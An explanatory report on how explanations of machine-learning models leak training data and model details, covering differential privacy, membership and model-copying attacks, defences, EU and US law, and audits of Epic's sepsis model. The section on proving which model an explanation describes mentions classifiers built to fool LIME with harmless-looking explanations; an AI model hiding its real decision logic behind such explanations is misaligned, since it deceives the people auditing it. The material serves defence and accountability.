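Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a hospital used a particular patient's record. Ignoring δ, seeing the result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 this factor is about 2.72, which would raise the observer's estimate to at most about 73%. An observer who starts at 1% can reach only about 2.7%. The limit also applies to attacks not yet invented. At ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can identify at most about 0.27% of members.

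Every release uses some of the privacy budget, and the amounts add up. Ten explanations at ε = 0.1 each use a total of ε = 1, which lets the observer reach 73% again.

A program meets the limit by adding random noise proportional to the most that one record could change the result. Suppose a hospital publishes the average lactate of 250,000 patients and counts any value above 20 as 20. Changing one patient's value moves the average by at most 20 / 250,000 = 0.00008. For ε = 0.1, the noise is typically 0.00008 / 0.1 = 0.0008, which is too small for a doctor to notice.

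Training a model privately lowers accuracy more, because each record affects the parameters over many steps. The usual method caps how far any record can move the parameters in one step, then adds noise to the step. In *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020) trained neural networks this way to classify film reviews and photographs of faces. The second column below follows from the definition of differential privacy, and the other two give the networks' accuracy on new cases.

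| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Film reviews | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 52% | 51% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 62% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 81% | 80% |
| No protection | 100% | 83.6% | 84.3% |

The reviews were either positive or negative, so the network with the strongest protection classified them barely better than a coin flip would. At ε = 10 the networks kept most of their accuracy, but the privacy guarantee at that setting rules out almost no leakage, although real attacks may extract much less than it allows.

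Hospitals may be able to avoid much of this loss of accuracy by starting with an image model that someone else has trained on a large general collection, then using private training on their own smaller, sensitive collection. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* found that this approach made attacks through explanations much less successful while preserving accuracy.

### Which explanations inherit the guarantee

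Any calculation that uses only a differentially private result keeps the same privacy guarantee. A gradient or a Grad-CAM heat map needs only the model and the current patient's record, so if the hospital trained the model with differential privacy, neither can reveal more about the training records than the model itself could. A competitor could still copy the model, but attacking the copy would not reveal more about those records either.

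The guarantee does not cover explanations that use the training records again, for example to show similar patients. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained an image model privately with ε = 8, then measured the share of training images that an attack on its explanations identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Private training cut this share from 10.4% to 0.2% for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, but only from 14.9% to 13.8% for ProtoDash, which shows real examples.

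Records used by the explanation method therefore need their own protection. Patel and colleagues' method fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for real records near the current case, much as LIME does with artificial ones. It limits each record's influence and adds noise at every step of fitting. With ε = 0.1 per explanation, it picked on average 3.9 of the five words that LIME ranked as most important in a film review.

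The method had millions of reviews, but a hospital with 2,000 scans would need far more noise, because the noise required shrinks as the number of records grows. The privacy budget would also run out quickly. A sepsis model that updates every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day for each patient. Explaining each score at ε = 0.1 would, by simple addition, use ε = 9.6 per patient per day, and explanations for other patients would add to that total because they draw on the same records.

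Patel and colleagues use less of the privacy budget by reusing earlier explanations. If a new case is close enough to an old one, the program returns the old explanation without using any budget. Otherwise, it can start fitting the new explanation from an earlier one, which takes fewer steps. The first 100 or so requests accounted for most of the budget used. After 4,500 explanations, the program could answer another 4,500 requests using only what it had already released, though less accurately.

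Some models allow a simpler solution. The Shapley values for the made-up sepsis score depend on the reference records only through three averages, so the hospital could add noise to those averages once and compute any number of explanations from them. For more complicated models, SHAP usually needs whole reference records. The hospital could use invented records instead, but the attributions would then compare the patient with people who do not exist.

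None of these methods protects the person whose record is being explained. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) argues that privately trained models do not suit widely used post-hoc explanation methods, and instead adds noise to the finished heat map. A strict guarantee for the explained record would need noise scaled to the largest possible difference between two patients' explanations. In the sepsis example, lactates of 0 and 10 give attributions that differ by 3.0, so at ε = 1 the noise would typically be about 3.0, four times the new patient's attribution of 0.75. Strict privacy requires that the explanation hardly depend on the patient's record, so the explanation would be of little use.

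### When counterfactuals weaken the protection

Ezzeddine and colleagues tested whether private training still works when a service also returns counterfactuals. The table shows the accuracy of their membership attack on the EEG data and of the model that predicts whether an eye is open.

| ε | Attack without counterfactuals | Attack with counterfactuals | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 43% | 82% |
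| 3 | 27% | 79% | 87% |
| 5 | 38% | 74% | 88% |
| 10 | 57% | 68% | 90% |
| No protection | 58% | 77% | 96% |

At ε = 3, the attack with counterfactuals was about as accurate as against the unprotected model. On a second dataset, where the task is to identify which building someone is in from Wi-Fi signals, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 44% to 70% at the same ε. Private training also reduced the model's accuracy much more on this dataset, from 100% to 75% at ε = 3 and to 40% at ε = 1.

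These results are consistent with the model's privacy guarantee, which did not cover the program that produced the counterfactuals because that program used the training records. Even a counterfactual covered by the guarantee could help an attacker get closer to the guarantee's limit, which at ε = 3 is about 95% certainty for someone who starts at 50%.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The test was probably unbalanced, because if half of the test records were members, 26% accuracy would be worse than guessing, and an attacker could be right 74% of the time by reversing every answer. Counterfactuals also helped the attacker find more members but, as with the unprotected model, hardly changed precision (67% to 69%).

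Ezzeddine and colleagues also tried training on fewer people's records, since a model cannot leak records that were not used to train it. Their program repeatedly added the records for which the current model's predictions were least certain. The building model reached full accuracy with 10% of the available records, while the EEG model needed 77%. This helps the people whose records are left out, but the records the program keeps are the hardest cases, which in a hospital might well be those of unusual patients.

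### Clipping, masking and noise

A cheaper approach is to make the explanation itself less exact. Suppose a hospital adds noise of about 0.15 to each attribution in the sepsis example. Someone who knows the weights and averages can still work backwards, but with more error:

| Input | Weight | Blur from noise of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.30 | 0.5 millimoles per litre |
| Heart rate | 0.02 | 7.5 beats a minute |
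| Age | 0.01 | 15 years |

The noise hides the patient's age but not the fact that a lactate of 4.0 is high. It also makes the explanation less faithful. Lactate's attribution is only 0.15 above heart rate's, so if the noise added to each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, heart rate will rank above lactate about one time in four.

An attacker who can repeat the request can average out the noise. With a hundred answers, each with fresh noise, the error for lactate would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. The software can return the same noisy answer to repeated requests, but the attacker might then submit slightly different records.

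A ranking without scores reveals less, but it still leaks some information. Suppose a leaked report ranks lactate above heart rate, and the attacker knows that the patient's heart rate was 110. Heart rate's attribution is then 0.60, and lactate's must be at least as large, so the patient's lactate was at least 3.5. A ranking also does little to protect a security tool, because an intruder mainly wants to know which behaviour set off the alarm, and the ranking still shows that.

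Ben Hmida and colleagues tested a set of defences on 15 explanation methods. For methods without adjustable settings, their program caps extreme attributions (clipping), sets weak ones to zero (masking) and then adds noise. For the others, it adjusts their settings, such as the number of regions into which LIME divides an image. It tries about 20 combinations and looks for one that leaks little and keeps the explanation useful.

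The defences cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. Unlike private training, they left the model's accuracy unchanged. But some explanation methods still leaked a lot. Integrated Gradients on traffic signs exposed 15.9% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, down from 43.5% without the defences.

Ben Hmida and colleagues say their defences have no formal guarantee. The program chose its settings by testing them against the researchers' own attack, and a different attack might work better. All the tests used small pictures of objects, animals or traffic signs, so nobody knows whether the figures would hold for a chest X-ray or a table of blood results.

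The researchers measured "usefulness" only by how little an explanation changed when the input changed slightly. They had considered a measure closer to faithfulness but dropped it because its values varied too much between methods. A blank heat map would be perfectly stable, so the 3.3% does not show that a doctor would learn as much from a hardened explanation.

Noise that protects one asset may do little to protect another. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test in which a simple perturbation of the explanations changed the accuracy of stolen copies by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another test, a defence blurred the model's confidence scores but not its explanations, and membership attacks that used the explanations still reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89. They also describe a method by Zhong, Chen and Rudin that gives faithful logical explanations while limiting what they reveal about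 the decision boundary.

### Grouped and synthetic cases

An explanation can describe a group of patients instead of a single real one. Rather than "a 67-year-old with a lactate of 1.9 and a heart rate of 84", it might describe patients aged 60 to 70 with a lactate of 1.5 to 2.0 and a heart rate of 80 to 90. The hospital would choose ranges that fit at least, say, ten real patients, so a reader could not tell which of them the explanation came from.

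Wide ranges can make a counterfactual false. Suppose that to find ten patients, the hospital has to widen the ranges to 1.5–2.5 for lactate and 80–110 for heart rate. The sepsis score at the top of these ranges is 0.75 + 2.20 + 0.70 = 3.65, which would still set off the alarm. Software can check for this before it displays the ranges. Grouping also fails if everyone in the group shares the secret. If all ten patients came from an HIV clinic, a reader who recognises any one of them learns that this person attended the clinic.

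A synthetic case describes a person who does not exist. Ezzeddine's *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* describes a generator that learns to produce counterfactuals under differential privacy, and another that does not need the dataset when it explains a case. The second still learns from the training records, so it could memorise some of them. Synthetic cases are therefore not automatically private. In the membership attacks on photographs, generated counterfactuals leaked more than blurred ones.

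Private counterfactuals can also make a model harder to copy. Oksuz and colleagues report that the differentially private generator removed almost all the benefit a copying attack gets from counterfactuals, while keeping some of their value to users. Privacy still conflicts with usefulness, because a patient or bank customer needs an exact and achievable change, and exact points near the decision boundary help an attacker copy the model.

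### Computing without sharing the records

In federated training, several hospitals or banks train one model together without pooling their records. Each trains on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters to a central server, which combines them. This avoids creating one large database that a thief could steal, but the model can still memorise records, and its explanations can reveal them.

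*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) simulated three banks with a total of 8,000 transactions. Its membership attack used SHAP explanations and was tested on 1,200 of them.

| System | Attack accuracy | Top ten features kept |
|---|---|---|
| One central model | 61.7% | 10 |
| Federated model | 51.6% | 10 |
| Federated model, noise on explanations | 49.8% | 8 |
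| Federated model, noise on the model itself | 49.9% | 7 |

Adding noise to the model made its fraud predictions no better than guessing, which is a good reason not to add noise to a finished set of decision trees. Adding noise to the explanations left the predictions unchanged, but its benefit is less clear. With 1,200 test cases, the fall from 51.6% to 49.8% could easily be chance, so losing the two features may have brought no benefit. The central and federated models also had different settings, which may account for part of the first fall.

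The stated budget of ε = 1.2 also understates the possible privacy loss. Gul and Homayounvala capped the length of each explanation's vector of scores at 0.8 and scaled the noise to that cap. But this type of noise must be scaled to the sum of the absolute differences between two explanations, which can reach about 10 when each has 40 scores. The worst-case ε is therefore about 15 per explanation.

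Encrypted computation solves a different problem. It lets a hospital use a vendor's model without showing the vendor a patient's record, and without the vendor showing the hospital its model. One form, secure multiparty computation, splits every number into random-looking parts. The hospital could split a lactate of 4.0 into 11.3 and −7.3 and send the parts to two separate companies. Each company multiplies its part by the model's weight for lactate, 0.30, giving 3.39 and −2.19. Neither result is meaningful alone, but they add up to 1.20, which is 0.30 times 4.0. Real systems also split the model's weights, and they use a form of arithmetic in which a single part reveals nothing.

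Neural networks also need steps that are harder to do on split numbers, so the computers must exchange many messages. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) adapts a version of SHAP to this setting. Most of the computation comes from running the model K × |D| times for each explanation, where K is the number of altered versions of the record and |D| is the number of reference records. With 100 versions and 1,000 reference patient records, one explanation takes 100,000 encrypted runs.

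Secure hardware is usually faster. Some processors have a protected area where a program can run on data that the machine's owner cannot read. The hospital and the vendor have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from these areas. With either approach, whoever reads the explanation can learn as much from it as if an ordinary computer had produced it.

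### Proving which model an explanation describes

A vendor that keeps its model secret could make decisions with one model and explain them with a different, more innocuous one. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a customer to check that an explanation comes from the model that made the decision, without seeing that model. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

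The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters but does not reveal them. When a customer asks for an explanation, the vendor runs LIME and returns the output, the explanation and a proof that the committed model produced the output and that the vendor ran LIME correctly. The customer contributes a random number that helps determine LIME's altered records, so the vendor cannot pick convenient ones.

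Producing a proof for a neural network took up to 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. The proof was 13 kilobytes and took about 0.12 seconds to check. A version of LIME that first finds the nearest point on the decision boundary took nearly five minutes. Converting the parameters to the number format the proofs require lowered the networks' accuracy by about one percentage point.

A minute and a half might be fast enough for a patient who disputes a decision, but not for a driver who has to take over. The fraud system flags about 3,900 transactions a day, so proofs at this speed would keep four such servers busy around the clock. The real workload would be far higher, because the tested networks had only two layers of 16 units and the tested tree models had five or six trees, while the fraud system has 250.

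The proof does not show that LIME's explanation is faithful. Yadav and colleagues also point out that the proof cannot stop a vendor from training a model to give biased outputs and explanations that look harmless. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME would pass, because the deception is inside the committed model. The method also reveals everything that the explanation reveals, so it protects the model only from the extra exposure of an inspection.

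### The cost for rare patients

Differential privacy can make a model worse for people with unusual records, who most need protection. Their records leak more because a model has to memorise them, and private training works by preventing that memorisation.

Suppose five patients in a hospital's training data have the same rare disease. If one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, five records can change it by a factor of at most e^(5ε). At ε = 0.1 this limit is 1.65, so the model would probably be much the same without these patients, which means it has learned almost nothing about their disease. At ε = 1 the limit is 148, so the model could learn something about the disease, but the noise may still hide the effect of so few patients.

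Patel and colleagues found a related problem with explanations. Their method used more of the privacy budget on cases from sparse parts of the census data than on cases from dense parts, probably because it could reuse fewer earlier explanations. A hospital with a fixed privacy budget would therefore have to give patients with unusual records fewer or less accurate explanations.

Overall accuracy can hide this harm, as in the earlier example of dialysis patients, so a hospital should compare the private and ordinary models for each group large enough to measure.

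### Faithful to a worse model

Adding noise to an explanation makes it a less accurate account of the model, whereas adding noise during training can leave the explanation accurate but make the model worse. When Patel and colleagues explained their face classifier at ε = 0.5, the important pixels were scattered at random. At weaker privacy settings, the area around the lips began to matter, as expected for a model that recognises smiles. The scattered map was a useful sign that the model was close to guessing, and smoothing it would have hidden the problem.

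None of these experiments tested protected explanations with practitioners. Patel and colleagues counted the words their method shared with LIME, Ben Hmida and colleagues measured stability, and Gul and Homayounvala counted the top features that remained. Ezzeddine and colleagues found that private training hardly changed the size of the changes their counterfactuals required. They called for user studies on whether such explanations still help people decide.

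Whether keeping eight of the top ten features is enough depends on which ones change. If a patient's lactate rose because of a seizure, the doctor needs to see that lactate set off the alarm. Dropping age from the list would do no harm, but ranking lactate lower might.

A trial comparing clinicians who see attributions with clinicians who do not could add a third group who see noisy attributions. If the noisy attributions helped as much as exact ones, the hospital could use the noisy ones instead.

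## Deciding who may see which explanation

A doctor needs an exact explanation of a patient's score, and no technical method can make that explanation safe for everyone else to read. Hospitals, security teams and carmakers therefore also have to decide who may see each explanation. European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and a company cannot refuse simply by calling the information a trade secret. But most sepsis alerts, intrusion alarms and driving manoeuvres fall outside that right, so organisations have to write many of the access rules themselves.

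### A refused phone contract

The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused a customer, known only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her credit as insufficient. CK asked how the firm had reached that result. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain, but the firm argued that a trade secret allowed it to say no more than it already had.

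The firm had told CK that it weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It had also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed the data used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. To check this information, she would also need the scores the firm had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Giving CK everything on this list would have disclosed the firm's formula and possibly other people's data, so the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

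The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this is a genuine right to an explanation, because people cannot contest a decision they do not understand. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must meet this duty even if its model is complicated.

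The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful. If the real rating differed from the one the firm sent to CK, the firm has to explain the difference, and a plausible account about equal weights would not be enough.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have affected the result, which is close to a counterfactual. Counterfactuals can help people copy models, but one answer per customer reveals little about the model. The risk grows if someone can open many accounts and collect an answer from each.

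### Who decides what is secret

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's parameters could easily qualify. The Court ruled that a company that wants to withhold such information, or other people's data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found that rule incompatible with the GDPR.

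The ruling moved the decision from the company to a body that can read the disputed material, but it did not give CK the formula. If that body is a data protection authority, its staff have a duty of professional secrecy. Courts can already limit access similarly in disputes over stolen trade secrets. They can restrict documents to a few people, who must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers, and publish the judgment with the secrets removed.

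The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A nurse who examines a patient after a sepsis alert makes their own decision, so the patient would normally have no such claim. But a nominal human check may not remove the duty. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a score as itself a decision when a third party relies heavily on it.

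### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It applies only if the organisation using the system based a decision on its output, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a human makes the decision.

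It covers only systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and it excludes the annex's entry on critical infrastructure. Medical devices and cars become high-risk through product safety law instead.

| System | Right under Article 86 |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that is high-risk only as a medical device | No |
| Software that prioritises emergency patients without assessing or diagnosing them | Yes |
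| Detector used solely for cybersecurity | No |
| Automated car | No |
| Credit score passed to a phone company | Yes, unless the GDPR already gives the right |

The second row follows the draft examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*. The third row follows those in its *Critical Infrastructure*, which does not classify software as high-risk if it monitors an energy grid's network for intruders. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few articles of the Act apply to cars, and Article 86 is not one of them.

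Some triage software is both a medical device and an Annex III system. Under the amended Act, such products go through the medical device assessment, but Article 86 has no exception for them, so its right to an explanation probably still applies. *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk begin only on 2 December 2027, so a patient would probably struggle to use the right before then.

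### The American position

US federal law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons, at least on request. Patients can obtain their medical records, which may include a risk score, but the hospital has no general duty to explain how a model produced the score.

American law defines trade secrets much as European law does, and judges can order a company to disclose a secret to a limited group, but they do not always do so. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a proprietary risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis and other defendants, although the company that made it would not reveal how it weighted the inputs. The court required written warnings about the score's limits instead of disclosure.

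### What authorities may inspect

For high-risk systems, the AI Act gives regulators much more information than it gives the public. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, regulators get full access to a provider's documentation and its training and test data, as far as their work requires. They can use a remote connection, so the provider need not send copies of thousands of patients' records. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. *Article 78* requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code.

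Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that these confidentiality rules favour companies, because authorities may ask only for what is "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define, while a company can often obstruct them just by claiming secrecy. The concern is reasonable for source code, where the company can dispute whether other tests were insufficient. It is weaker for documents and data, because Article 74 gives authorities full access. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling also weakens the argument, since it requires companies to hand over disputed material, though it interprets the GDPR, not the AI Act.

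### Different explanations for different people

Graded access means giving each recipient a different explanation under different conditions. An organisation could start from a scheme like this one:

| Recipient | Explanation | Logging and query limit | Duty of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | Detailed reasons for cases assigned to them | Every view logged; limit a little above a normal workload | Employment contract or professional secrecy |
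| Affected person | Short, plain account of their own case | Every answer logged; one per decision, with a right to a review | None, since they may want to share it |
| Developer | Attributions and errors across many cases | Every query and export logged; no fixed limit, but work stays on the owner's computers | Contract that bans copying the model or identifying people |
| Auditor or investigator | The model, its data and past explanations | Independent log; no fixed limit | Legal duty or signed agreement |

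Oksuz and colleagues point out that limiting queries is not the main defence for an explanation that someone has already shared or stolen. Stored explanations therefore need a deletion date and the same protection as the records they describe.

A nurse using a hospital's sepsis model sees the values behind the score and which values are missing, and can change one and run the model again. The software accepts only the charts of patients in the nurse's care. This restriction matters more than a daily limit, because an attacker may need just one request to test whether the record of someone outside the nurse's care was in the training data. A limit of twenty reruns per patient per day would rarely hinder care and would slow the copying of a model made of many decision trees, but it would not protect a three-input score, which anyone can copy with four queries.

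A patient who asks gets a few sentences, such as "The score used your blood results, heart rate and age. Your lactate raised it most. A doctor examined you before prescribing antibiotics." The answer contains no one else's record. Epic's engineers could log in to the hospital's computers to study attributions for a thousand past alerts. They wouldn't receive a copy of the file, because they or a thief could use it to reconstruct blood results. An auditor also sees the training records and the log of alerts that staff overruled.

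An analyst using an intrusion detector sees which behaviour set off the alarm and what the machine is for, but not the exact thresholds. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alarm can cover 96 in an eight-hour shift, so the system could allow 120 explanations per shift and warn a supervisor if a login is used to request more or to open cases assigned to others. This would catch an intruder collecting explanations in bulk with a stolen login, but could miss one who opens only the alarms about their own activity.

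When the system disconnects an employee's laptop, the employee learns that the laptop made unusual connections and whom to contact, but not how many connections would have been acceptable. Engineers can see the full detection logic but need a colleague's approval to export any of it. After a breach, the investigator needs the version of the model that was running at the time, so the company has to keep old versions.

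In an automated car, drivers and passengers cannot submit scenes of their own, so query limits hardly matter. The driver gets a short reason for what the car does, ideally before an emergency. An injured pedestrian gets a plain account of what the car detected and did, and footage of themselves with other people's faces blurred. Engineers get the planned paths, concept scores and video for the incidents they are working on.

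The crash investigator gets the raw video and logs, the software version, and a way to rerun the planner on the recorded scene. Within a day, the company should also send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short code calculated from the files, so that the regulator can detect later edits without storing the video. Cruise's reports in 2023 were incomplete, which is a good reason not to accept a company's own summary in place of the records.

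### What outsiders learned about Epic's sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model was proprietary, but researchers at the University of Michigan could test it without the formula. In a study published in 2021, they compared its scores from 38,455 hospital stays with what happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, including 843 with sepsis, so it caught 33% of the sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* repeats the 33% and 12% figures.

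Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

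Someone with only the scores and outcomes can therefore measure how often a model is wrong, for which patients, and whether its alerts come before treatment. The first version was a regression with the same weights everywhere, so someone with enough charts and scores could probably have estimated those weights, if the licence allowed it.

Outside researchers have a harder time finding the cause of an error. For example, they have to run the model again with a doctor's antibiotic order removed to tell whether a score rose because of the order or because the patient was getting sicker. The vendor can let them do this without revealing the formula.

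Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Dutta and colleagues report that hospitals now train the model on their own patients and that it now uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, though with many false alarms and large differences between institutions. These results are better than those from 2021, but the hospitals and definitions differ, so the change in AUC is not an exact measure of the improvement.

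An Epic spokesperson told the reporter Vaidya that a recent critical review mostly covered the company's first-generation models, and that Epic already advises customers to test models locally. Both points are fair, but local training makes outside scrutiny harder because the four health systems were testing separately trained copies. Another hospital that uses the model cannot assume its copy performs as well, and the public cannot find out unless that hospital publishes its results.

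### Trusting the auditor

When an audit is confidential, the public has to trust an auditor whose work it cannot check. The auditor may depend on the company for future business, or may not have had enough time to find a fault. Secrecy also lets a company hide a fault it knows about. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model when outsiders showed that it missed two-thirds of cases at the threshold they tested.

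Publishing a summary of the audit would meet part of this objection. For a hospital model, the summary could give the number of patients tested, the missed cases and false alarms, and results for every group large enough that nobody in it is identifiable. It should also state who paid for the audit and what the auditor asked for but did not receive, so that readers can judge the audit itself. Details of an unrepaired weakness in a detector would help intruders, so the company could withhold them until it had fixed the problem or a deadline of perhaps 90 days had passed.

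Independent testing further reduces the need for trust because several teams can repeat it and compare results. It requires contracts that let hospitals share scores with researchers and publish the findings. It works best for common events such as sepsis. Outsiders would need very many journeys to measure a rare driving fault, so they would have to rely more on simulated scenes and access to crash logs.

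Regulators can also test the auditors. They could plant known faults in a practice model and see how many each auditor finds. A cryptographic proof could show that the company uses the same model an auditor approved.

These measures are easier to demand in medicine than in network security. The vendor of a sepsis model keeps its formula secret mainly for commercial reasons, and a hospital can require published test results as a condition of purchase. A security team has a better reason to withhold details, because an intruder could use them the same day.
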